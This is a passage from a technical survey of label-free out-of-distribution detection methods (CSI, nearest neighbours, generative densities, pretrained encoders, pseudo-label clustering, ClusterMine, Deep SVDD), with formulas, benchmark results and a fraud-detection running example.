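Rotation hurts when the encoder has to ignore it, and Tack and colleagues found that it helps when the encoder has to notice it. Their method, CSI, turns every image in a batch by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and treats the four versions as different images. Two altered copies of an upright horse are still partners, but an upright horse and the same horse on its side now push each other away. A second loss trains a small classifier to predict the rotation. The two losses add up to

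$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls-SI}},$$

where the first term is the contrastive loss on the enlarged batch and the second is the cross-entropy for the rotation. The rotated images act as artificial OOD examples, and the rotation classifier has four classes even when the ID data has only one.

The basic CSI score for an input $x$ uses the outputs $z$ of the projection head and the stored training images $x_m$:

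$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \,\operatorname{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \lVert z(x)\rVert.$$

The basic score multiplies an input's cosine similarity to the closest training image by the length of its representation, which tends to be larger for ID inputs after contrastive training. An input with similarity 0.9 and length 10 scores 9, and one with the same similarity and length 6 scores 5.4. The full score repeats this calculation for all four rotations, comparing each rotated input with training images turned the same way. It then adds the rotation classifier's logits for the correct rotations, with weights that put the terms on a common scale. An upright ID photograph should therefore score well partly because the network can classify its orientation.

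In the test with one ID class, treating rotated images as different from the originals raised SimCLR's AUROC from 87.9% to 91.6%, and adding the rotation classifier raised it to 94.3%. A linear classifier trained to recognize the CIFAR-10 classes was about as accurate on CSI's features (90.2%) as on SimCLR's (90.5%). Features that work about equally well for classification can therefore differ in how well they work for detection.

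Tack and colleagues chose rotation by checking how easily a SimCLR detector could tell altered ID images from the originals, a test that requires no real OOD data. The rule worked for photographs of objects, which have a natural upright position. When the ID data were textures, which have no such position, rotation made detection worse and adding noise worked better. A developer who uses CSI on customer accounts would have to think of alterations that turn an honest account into something an honest customer would never produce, because the method only provides a way to compare candidates.

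Tack and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-18 architecture with class labels, combining each label with the rotation. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC against house numbers was 99.8% without labels and 97.9% with them, while against CIFAR-100 it was 89.2% without labels and 92.2% with them. On ImageNet-30, a set of photographs in 30 classes, the average over eight OOD datasets was 89.9% without labels and 95.0% with them. The AUROC was nearly the same for food (89.2% without labels and 88.9% with them) but rose considerably with labels for pets (from 85.2% to 97.4%) and places (from 78.3% to 94.0%). The labelled networks used maximum softmax probability as their score, so these differences reflect the change of score as well as the labels.

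### Deep nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the mean and covariance altogether. Their detector takes the features $\phi(x)$ from the layer before the logits, scales them to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest stored example:

$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert, \qquad z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}.$$

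For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so with $k = 1$ the score ranks inputs in the same order as the first factor of the CSI score. A larger $k$ makes the detector less sensitive to a single unusual stored example. The best values of $k$ were 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

Without scaling the features to length 1, the average FPR95 on ImageNet was about 61 percentage points higher. ID features are usually longer than OOD features, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. ID inputs can therefore have larger distances than OOD inputs. CSI relies on ID features being longer but avoids this problem by measuring length separately from direction.

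On the same ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. When the encoder was trained with the labelled contrastive loss, the figures were 11.07% and 16.52%. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 38.47% and the Mahalanobis distance 63.24%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make it less plausible that each class follows a normal distribution. Storing 1% of the ImageNet training images worked almost as well as storing all of them, with an FPR95 of 39.18%.

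The paper therefore gives good reason to prefer nearest neighbours once the features have been learned, but all of its encoders were trained with class labels. Later studies applied the score to encoders trained without labels.

Sun and colleagues also connect the score to probability density. If the $k$-th neighbour of $z$ is at distance $r_k$, roughly $k$ of the $n$ stored points lie in a region whose size grows as $r_k^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of feature dimensions. This gives the density estimate

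$$\hat p_{\text{id}}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

with a constant $c$. A large distance means a low density, and the authors show that thresholding the distance matches the best possible decision rule based on this estimate if OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense ID regions. The estimate itself may be poor. One term in its stated error rate is $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$, which is still 0.99 for 512 dimensions, 50,000 stored images and $k = 50$. The theory therefore offers little assurance about real encoders unless their features occupy far fewer dimensions than the network provides.

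### Why modelling the density of images fails

A nearest-neighbour score can be treated as a rough density estimate, but a better density model doesn't necessarily make a better detector. Generative models can estimate the density of whole images without labels, yet they can give OOD images higher densities than familiar ones, contrary to what researchers expected for years. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow then gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

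The measure, bits per dimension, is lower when density is higher. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. An image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap of 1.075 is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing.

The main explanation is that the house-number images have roughly the same mean as the CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it. For two distributions with the same mean $x_0$, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the difference in average log density between OOD data $q$ and training data $p^*$ as

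$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

Near a peak, log density curves downward, so its second derivatives are negative. If the OOD data have the smaller variance, the difference in variance is also negative, making the product positive and the average density of the OOD data higher. For example, under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, inputs with variance 0.25 have an average log density 0.375 higher than inputs drawn from the distribution itself. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference grows to 1,152. As the formula predicts, making images greyer, which moves their pixel values closer to the mean, raised their density under Glow.

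The midpoint in the two-cluster example got the best global score for a related reason, which is that a model's density can be highest where there is no data. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 55 units from the mean, although the density is greatest at the mean. One fix is therefore to test for typicality, which means checking whether an input's density is close to the usual density of ID data. Another, the likelihood ratio, divides the density by that of a second model trained on corrupted images, so that the background statistics shared by both models largely cancel. Simple images tend to get high densities, so a third fix corrects for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the image.

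These repairs help detect house numbers but help much less with photographs similar to the ID data. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, collected earlier results with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The typicality test had an AUROC of 87.0% against house numbers but only 54.8% against CIFAR-100. A repair's performance can also depend heavily on the implementation. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 6.4% against house numbers in this collection and 91.2% in Tack and colleagues' collection.

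Reconstruction scores avoid computing a density. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the detector treats a large error as a sign of OOD data. When Sehwag and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it against images of house numbers, its AUROC was 2.5%, meaning that in nearly every pair of one CIFAR-10 image and one house number, the CIFAR-10 image had the larger error. Plain images are probably easy to rebuild even for a network that has never seen their subject.

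Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, offer a stronger form of reconstruction. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an input, has a model trained on ID images remove it, and compares the result with the original. LMD hides parts of the image and has the model fill them in. A model trained only on animals and vehicles should change a house number into something else. In the results Barkley and colleagues collected, the AUROC against house numbers was 39.0% for DDPM-OOD and 99.2% for LMD, but against CIFAR-100 it was only 53.6% and 60.4%. Both methods are also slow. DDPM-OOD needs about 350 network evaluations per image and LMD about 10,000, whereas a distance score needs one.

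*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the density of the ID data is the best possible score if OOD data are uniformly distributed. This agrees with the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which depends only on the ID density when $p_{\text{ood}}$ is constant. But nearly all inputs drawn uniformly over pixel values would look like noise, whereas the OOD inputs that cause trouble are photographs of other things.

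A density model works much better on representations than on pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that pixel densities mostly reflect colour, brightness and texture. They instead trained a diffusion model on the outputs of pretrained encoders and used it to compute the densities of those outputs. With the best encoder trained without labels, this method averaged an AUROC of 93.16% on ImageNet. Nearest neighbours averaged 93.10% with the same encoder, so the more elaborate density estimate brought essentially no benefit.

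### Large pretrained encoders

SSD and CSI train an encoder on the ID data alone. Since then, developers have increasingly used encoders pretrained on much larger datasets, without training them further. The detector then only stores ID representations and measures distances, but whether it is label-free depends on how its encoder was trained.

The encoders in the table below learned from images without class labels or captions. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. Both trained on ImageNet images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 extend DINO to much larger collections (142 million images for DINOv2). The first three results are averages from Ding and colleagues over one near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets. The other three are averages from Barkley and colleagues over two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard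 and NINCO, with a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID data.

| Encoder | ID data | Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 66.6 |
| DINO | ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 87.3 |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 93.1 |
| DINOv3, small | ImageNet-200 | Global Mahalanobis | 70.7 |
| DINOv3, base | ImageNet-200 | Global Mahalanobis | 79.7 |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet-200 | Global Mahalanobis | 88.7 |

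MAE and DINO share an architecture and a training set, so the gap of more than 20 points between them comes mainly from the surrogate task. MAE's features separated ImageNet from textures well (AUROC 89.0%) but did slightly worse than chance on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist (48.0%). Filling in missing patches requires detailed information about local appearance, which helps little in deciding whether a picture shows a familiar kind of thing. DINOv2 reached 99.1% on iNaturalist and 86.7% on the near-OOD dataset, ImageNet-O. Its FPR95 on ImageNet-O was 57.6%, so it would accept more than half of those images.

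Barkley and colleagues compared the global Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, which uses a small diffusion model to examine the local shape of the density around each representation. On the ImageNet-200 task, the gap between the two scores shrank from 9.3 points with the smallest DINOv3 encoder to 0.5 with the largest. They conclude that the choice of score matters less as encoders improve, but their evidence covers only two scores. They also used some OOD data to choose ReSCOPED's noise level, on a validation task that separated house numbers from celebrity faces. The Mahalanobis distance needed no such step and was slightly better with the largest encoder.

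Other work suggests that details of the score still matter. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 pretrained models and found that Mahalanobis detection worked much better on some than on others, largely because the lengths of their features varied. Scaling features to length 1, as SSD did in 2021, consistently improved detection. The scores use class means, so these results don't show how well detection works without labels.

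The same care is necessary with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. In *ClusterMine* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance on a large CLIP encoder had an average AUROC of 90.05% over six OOD datasets, and 85.22% on NINCO. However, *ClusterMine* lists this detector among the methods that require the names of the ID classes. The encoder had also learned from captions, which often name what a picture shows, so the detector uses human descriptions in both pretraining and scoring.

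For text, Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3 language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word and need no class labels. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the detector must reject requests outside the supported types. The global Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 79.1% with BERT, a language model from 2018, and 90.3% with the largest Qwen3 model tested. The second task was to separate film reviews from other kinds of text, where the differences are easy to see, and BERT did slightly better, at 96.5% against 95.1%.

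In 2021, SSD had an AUROC of 69.6% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD. ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on the same pair with the large DINOv3 encoder, close to models trained on the ID labels. Much of this gain probably comes from the encoder's additional training images. A large web collection almost certainly contains many cats, ships and lorries, so the encoder has most likely learned from pictures like the OOD ones, though nobody marked them as OOD. Its features can also miss the distinction a user cares about, especially when the OOD data are held-out classes of the ID dataset. Encoders trained on photographs or text are not useful for the review site, because its accounts are lists of 25 numbers. The site's developers would have to train their own encoder on a few thousand known accounts and choose the alterations themselves.

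## Clusters and mined names as substitutes for classes

A network trained on a single class learns nothing, but a developer can create more classes by using an algorithm to sort the known data into clusters. Each example's cluster number, called its pseudo-label, serves as its class label, and the developer can then train a classifier as usual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) clustered ID photographs and then fine-tuned a pretrained network to predict the clusters.

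### Clustering, then classifying

For the clustering, Cohen and colleagues used a method called SCAN. It trains an encoder by contrastive learning and finds each training image's nearest neighbours. It then trains a classifier $C$ that gives every image a vector of $K$ probabilities, one per cluster. For an image $x$ and a neighbour $\tilde{x}$, the loss is

$$-\log\big(C(x)\cdot C(\tilde{x})\big).$$

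With two clusters, if an image and its neighbour both get the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the neighbour gets (0.1, 0.9) instead, the loss is 1.71. The classifier could bring this loss to zero by putting every image in one cluster, so SCAN also rewards clusters of equal size. Finally, SCAN trains the classifier further on its own assignments.

In the second stage, a network pretrained on a large image collection trains for five epochs (passes through the data) to predict the pseudo-labels. The detector then uses the nearest-neighbour score. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance is riskier here, because images assigned to the wrong cluster distort that cluster's covariance.

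With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, this training raised a large ResNet's AUROC from 86.5% to 93.3%. Applying SCAN's loss directly to the pretrained network gave only 89.3%, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the network forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. The second stage can also cause forgetting, and the AUROC after individual epochs varied between 88.9% and 92.9%. Picking the best epoch would require OOD examples, so the method averages the network's weights over all five epochs, which gives the 93.3%.

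A stronger pretrained network reached 96.7%, compared with 98.4% for a similar method that used the true CIFAR-10 labels. SCAN's clusters matched the true classes for 88.3% of the images, so fairly inaccurate pseudo-labels seem to have been enough for good detection. But both pretrained networks had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, so only the ID labels were missing.

For ImageNet-30, Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by using CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions. Training on pseudo-labels raised its average AUROC over seven OOD datasets from 93.4% to 96.5%. SCAN's own features, learned without a pretrained network, had an AUROC of 90.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, about the same as CSI and SSD. Against house numbers, their AUROC was 94.3%, well below CSI's 99.8%.

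### Clusters that follow the wrong thing

The result depends heavily on the clustering algorithm. K-means places $K$ centres among the features, then repeats two steps: it assigns each example to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its examples. Using k-means instead of SCAN, Cohen and colleagues raised the AUROC only from 86.5% to 87.3%.

Clusters can also form around properties unrelated to the distinction a user cares about. *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026), which addresses matching photographs of the same person across cameras, lists viewpoint, lighting and background clutter among the causes of unreliable clusters. *Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization* (2025) warns that a network trained on k-means pseudo-labels may focus on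 background noise instead of the machine it should monitor.

If an animal dataset is clustered by background, the classifier learns to tell meadows from beaches. An unknown animal in a familiar meadow may then look ID, and a known animal in a new place may look OOD. Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can also steer the clusters. Someone who wants to detect unusual colours could choose image alterations that produce clusters based on colour.

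The number of clusters determines how fine the pseudo-classes are, as *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) notes. It can range from a single class to a separate class for every image, as in contrastive learning. Between these extremes, the exact number may matter little. With ImageNet-30 as the in-distribution data and photographs of birds as the OOD data, 10, 20 and 30 clusters gave AUROCs of 99.1%, 98.3% and 98.9%, compared with 93.8% without training on pseudo-labels. However, this test used only one OOD dataset and no more than 30 clusters, the number of true classes.

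Equal cluster sizes are a more serious problem for the review site. Suppose 900 of 1,000 honest accounts belong to occasional customers and 100 to professional musicians. Two clusters of 500 would split the occasional customers, and the classifier would learn whatever arbitrary difference separates the clusters. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to do worse on unbalanced data for this reason. They also expect trouble with images that don't show one main object in the centre.

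### K-means pseudo-labels on graphs

Yang and colleagues compared true classes with k-means pseudo-labels on the two graphs that have recorded classes. They used two detectors that normally need class labels. OODGAT relies on the class probabilities from a graph neural network, and GNNSafe computes an energy score from such a network's logits. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Dataset | Detector | True classes | K-means pseudo-labels |
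|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | OODGAT | 74.13 | 52.76 |
| WikiCS | GNNSafe | 73.35 | 64.15 |
| Squirrel | OODGAT | 58.84 | 57.78 |
| Squirrel | GNNSafe | 56.38 | 49.52 |

On WikiCS, OODGAT lost nearly all its advantage over chance. GNNSafe lost less than half as much, so the size of the loss depends on the detector as well as the labels. The ID and OOD classes in WikiCS are all subfields of computer science, so a network trained on the true labels learns the kind of distinction that the test requires.

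OODGAT's small loss on Squirrel is weak evidence that pseudo-labels can replace true ones, because even the true labels gave it an AUROC of only 58.84%, where chance is 50%. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that Squirrel's classes are five bands of monthly page traffic, whereas the features record which nouns an article contains. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls these classes "artificial". According to *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026), only 22% of Squirrel's edges connect articles of the same class, and random edges between five equally large classes would do so 20% of the time.

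Squirrel also contains duplicates. Platonov and colleagues found that 2,978 of its 5,201 nodes share their traffic figure and neighbours with other nodes. Copies of one article can appear in both the training and test data, and removing the duplicates changed the ranking of classifiers considerably. Nobody has measured how the duplicates affect these OOD results.

The WikiCS result shows that replacing true classes with clusters can ruin a detector, but two datasets are too few to show how often this happens, especially when one has such strange classes. Yang and colleagues also tested only k-means, which did little for photographs either, and a better clustering algorithm might preserve more of the performance. They don't give the number of clusters, and they report averages of five runs without the spread, so the one-point difference on Squirrel may be noise. K-means pseudo-labels can still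 be useful, since OODGAT reached 82.54% with them on the Amazon accounts, which have no true classes for comparison.

### Class names without labelled images

Vision-language models such as CLIP offer another substitute for labels. CLIP's image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space. To build a detector, a developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each of the $C$ ID classes. If $f$ is the vector of an image and $g_j$ that of the phrase for class $j$, the products $f\cdot g_j$, divided by a temperature $\tau$, serve as logits, and softmax converts them to class probabilities $p_j$. The text vectors thus replace a classifier's last layer. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, uses the largest of these probabilities as its score. Researchers call such detectors zero-shot because they need no training on ID images, but they still need a complete list of the ID classes.

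MCM has the same weakness as the maximum softmax probability. If the ID classes are cow, cat and fish, a photograph of a dog may get a high probability for "cat". In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by teaching CLIP to recognize when a phrase does not apply. They found that the original CLIP couldn't reliably match images with phrases such as "a photo without a dog".

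CLIPN keeps both CLIP encoders fixed and adds a second text encoder for negative phrases, which starts as a copy of the first. For each class, it compares the image with the ordinary phrase and with the negative one, whose vector is $g_j^{\text{no}}$:

$$p_j^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{f\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{f\cdot g_j/\tau} + e^{f\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}.$$

The new encoder learns from CC-3M, a collection of captioned web images. One loss pushes $p^{\text{no}}$ towards 0 when an image is paired with its own caption and towards 1 when it is paired with another image's caption. A second loss moves each caption's vector away from the vector of its negative version. CLIPN also learns a series of vectors that replace negating words such as "a photo without".

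At test time, the better of CLIPN's two decision rules creates an extra class for unknown inputs, with probability

$$p_{C+1} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{C} (1 - p_j^{\text{no}})\,p_j,$$

and rejects the image if this exceeds every $p_j$. Suppose the dog gets probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for cow, cat and fish, and $p^{\text{no}}$ values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The unknown class then gets 0.835, so CLIPN rejects the image even though "cat" got 0.7. For a real cat with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 and $p^{\text{no}}$ values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the unknown class gets only 0.18.

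With ImageNet as ID data, CLIPN averaged 93.10% AUROC and 31.10% FPR95 over four OOD datasets, compared with 90.76% and 42.74% for MCM. Wang and colleagues took the MCM figures from its original paper, so the two encoders may differ in more than the negative phrases. One of the four datasets, Places, is also a poor test. *ClusterMine* cites an estimate that almost 60% of it overlaps with ImageNet's classes, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting many of its images. Wang and colleagues are unsure whether CLIPN would work on medical or satellite images.

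Later methods mostly add names to the ID list. NegLabel searches a large vocabulary for words unlike the ID names and treats a match with one of them as evidence that an image is OOD. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to propose such words, and *Vision Also You Need* (2026) generates them from images as well as text. All three start from the ID names. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that even when a class name is correct, its text vector generally lies in the wrong place to represent images of that class.

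### Mining the names from the images

ClusterMine removes the need for a list of ID classes. It takes unlabelled ID images, a CLIP model and a large vocabulary, and works out which words describe the images:

1. It clusters the ID images by their CLIP features. For ImageNet, the default is 4,000 clusters.
2. It matches each image with the closest entry in the vocabulary, which by default consists of about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English.
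3. The images in each cluster vote, and the most common word becomes the cluster's name. Several clusters can share a name, so the 4,000 clusters produce about 1,500 names.
4. These names form the positive set, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the negative set.

If 60 of the 100 images in a cluster match "ragdoll", 25 match "siamese" and 15 match "pillow", only "ragdoll" joins the positive set. "Pillow" stays in the negative set unless it wins in another cluster. The score of a new image with vector $h$ is the share of its total similarity that goes to positive names:

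$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{z\in \text{pos}} e^{h\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_{z\in \text{pos}} e^{h\cdot z/\tau} + \sum_{z\in \text{neg}} e^{h\cdot z/\tau}}.$$

ClusterMine uses a temperature ten times lower than in CLIP's training, probably to keep many weakly matching negative names from outweighing a stronger positive match. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with one positive name and 0.2 with each of 77,500 negative names. At a temperature of 0.01, each negative term is tiny compared with the positive one, but together they outweigh it and the score is 0.22. At 0.001, the score is practically 1.

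The table compares methods that use the same large CLIP model, with ImageNet as ID data. The figures are averages over six OOD datasets chosen for their small overlap with ImageNet. PLP labels each ID image with the closest class name and trains a linear classifier on those labels. PosMine is a simpler version of ClusterMine that uses no clusters and keeps every word that at least 100 ID images match.

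| Method | Needs ID class names | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Yes | 92.46 | 35.22 |
| NegLabel, with 40,000 negative words | Yes | 92.27 | 35.31 |
| PLP | Yes | 94.45 | 27.29 |
| PosMine | No | 94.46 | 26.41 |
| ClusterMine | No | 94.56 | 25.26 |

Mined names thus worked at least as well as the official ones. The size of the list doesn't explain this, since about 1,000 mined names gave an AUROC of 93.84%, while ImageNet's own 1,000 names, scored the same way, gave 93.08%. Extending the official list with the 500 most similar words lowered its AUROC to 92.88%. The clusters contributed little, as PosMine was only 0.1 points behind. Their main advantage is that the number of clusters hardly affects the result, whereas PosMine's minimum of 100 images is hard to choose without OOD examples.

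ClusterMine also handles changes of style fairly well, such as a sketch of a Ragdoll that a breed classifier should accept. When sketches of ImageNet classes replaced the ID test photographs, its AUROC fell to 92.47%, which was above MCM's 89.13% but slightly below the 93.06% of NegLabel, which is given the true class names.

ClusterMine's results are weaker with a small CLIP model, with an average AUROC of 80.3% on near OOD data and 89.6% on far OOD data. The previously reported figures for AdaNeg, which receives the ID names and adapts its negative words to the test images, were 76.7% and 96.4%.

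Using WordNet as the vocabulary makes the ImageNet test easier, because ImageNet took its classes from WordNet. ClusterMine recovered 76% of the class names from WordNet but only 28% from a different vocabulary of about 270,000 words, and its AUROC fell to 92.90%. Adding the missing class names to that vocabulary raised the AUROC to 94.10%. A developer with specialized images would need a vocabulary that covers them, and the review site would also need a model that connects accounts with words.

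Human supervision also remains in the CLIP model, which learned from captions. The default model was trained on DFN-5B, a dataset described in *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023). A smaller model selected the dataset's image-caption pairs from a pool of 42 billion. That smaller model had been trained on 357 million pairs with captions verified by people, and then on three further datasets, including ImageNet with its class labels turned into captions. In a smaller experiment, training the selecting model on these three datasets raised the ImageNet accuracy of models trained on the selected data from 62.4% to 67.8%. ClusterMine receives no ImageNet labels, but its encoder learned from images and captions that were selected partly using those labels.

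## Scoring by the error left after training toward a fixed target

Pseudo-labels and mined names both depend on how an algorithm sorts the known data. A target vector, which is a fixed vector that a network learns to output for a known ID input, avoids the sorting. The developer can give every input the same target or compute a different one for each input with a random function, and neither choice needs any annotation. After training, the detector scores a new input $x$ by the error that remains:

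$$r(x) = \lVert f(x) - t(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $f$ is the trained network and $t(x)$ is the target. A large error suggests that the input is OOD. The basic methods need only the known ID set, and they work on any data a network can process, including the review site's lists of 25 numbers.

### Deep SVDD: one target for every input

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, gave every input the same target. Their method, Deep SVDD, adapts support vector data description, an older technique that looks for the smallest sphere containing most of the data. A network $\phi$ with weight matrices $W^1, \dots, W^L$ maps the $n$ known inputs to vectors, and training minimizes

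$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i) - c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term pulls the outputs toward the centre $c$, and the second penalizes large weights. The score of a new input is the squared distance between its output and the centre, $\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2$. The detector therefore stores only the network and $c$, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector stores a network and representations of the known data.

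To choose the centre $c$, Ruff and colleagues first train an autoencoder on the ID data and keep its encoder as the starting network. They set $c$ to the mean of the encoder's outputs and keep it fixed while the weights change.

A second version of the loss allows some known inputs to lie outside a sphere of radius $R$. It replaces the first term with

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\; \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\}.$$

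At the best radius, at most a share $\nu$ of the known inputs lies outside the sphere. With $\nu = 0.01$ and 4,300 known accounts, at most 43 can lie outside. This allowance could be useful if the moderators have let a few fraudsters through.

To bring the known inputs together, the network has to discard what varies among them and use what they share. Suppose honest customers differ widely in how many reviews they write but all spread them over months. The network can map these customers to one point by discarding the number of reviews and using their timing. An account that posts forty reviews in one night would land far from that point, but a fraudster who differs from honest customers only in the number of reviews would not.

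### How a network can cheat

If a network outputs $c$ for every input, the distance term is zero, and even fraudsters and random noise get a perfect score. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that several common design choices allow it.

Consider a network with one input and one output, $\phi(x) = wx + b$, and a centre at 3. Setting $w = 0$ and $b = 3$ makes the output 3 for every input, so the error is always zero. Without the bias term $b$, setting $w = 0$ makes the output 0, which leaves a squared error of 9. If training can also move the centre to 0, the error is again zero for every input.

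A bounded activation function can act as a hidden bias. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a feature is positive for every known input, a large weight can push the sigmoid close to 1 for all of them, and the next layer can multiply by 3 to reach a target of 3. Deep SVDD therefore uses no bias terms and preferably an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no upper bound. It also keeps the centre fixed at a point that the network would not output if all its weights were zero.

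These restrictions rule out the constant solutions in the proofs, but a constant input column can still act as a bias. If one of the 25 columns equals 1 for every known account, the network can produce the same output for all of them by using only that column and ignoring the other 24. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that Deep SVDD is not fully robust to collapse, and adds a penalty for batches whose outputs vary too little. According to *MADCluster* (2025), the restrictions can also limit performance. The paper describes alternatives that update the centre during training, including one that trains an autoencoder at the same time. The autoencoder probably helps because it can't rebuild different inputs from a constant.

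### Results on single image classes

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with one class at a time as ID data and the rest as OOD. The table gives the average AUROCs in per cent. Kernel density estimation adds up small bumps of density, one around each training example.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel one-class classifier | 91.3 | 64.8 |
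| Kernel density estimation | 86.9 | 64.9 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 89.7 | 59.4 |
| Deep SVDD, with radius | 93.5 | 63.3 |
| Deep SVDD, without radius | 94.8 | 64.8 |

Deep SVDD was clearly best on digits, but on photographs it did no better than the two kernel methods. The kernel classifier had a small advantage because Ruff and colleagues chose one of its settings using a tenth of the test data. Density estimation did not have this advantage but still beat Deep SVDD on frogs, by 74.9% to 67.7%. Ruff and colleagues suggest that frog photographs share overall colours, which a network built from local image filters may not use well. With birds as the ID class, Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, close to chance.

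These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. CSI, the contrastive method that treats rotated images as outliers, reached 94.3% on the same CIFAR-10 test two years later, though with a larger network.

Ruff and colleagues also trained Deep SVDD on 780 photographs of stop signs and tested it on signs that an attacker had subtly altered. The AUROC was 80.3%, against 79.1% for the autoencoder, a gap well within the variation between runs. The highest-scoring inputs included both altered signs and badly cropped photographs of ordinary ones. Training toward a single target gives the network no information about which of these differences matters.

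### Small errors in the wrong places

A low training loss doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking, even when the network avoids collapse. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, prove this with a function that maps an input $x$ to a point at distance $1/(\alpha\lVert x\rVert)$ from the centre. If the ID data follow a standard normal distribution in $d > 2$ dimensions, the average squared distance is

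$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)},$$

which approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows. With $d = 25$ and $\alpha = 10$, it is about 0.0004. Yet an ordinary input of length 5 ends up 0.02 from the centre, and a wildly unusual one of length 50 only 0.002 away. The ranking is exactly backwards.

The proof omits the penalty on weights and shows only that such functions exist. A plain ReLU network without bias terms couldn't learn this function, because doubling the network's input doubles its output. But milder versions of the problem seem to occur in practice. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on artificial data with a known density, and its distances did not reliably follow that density in 2 to 128 dimensions. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports large empty regions inside the learned sphere, where an OOD input could land and be scored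 as normal. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that the centre and radius come from rules of thumb and don't solve the stated optimization problem.

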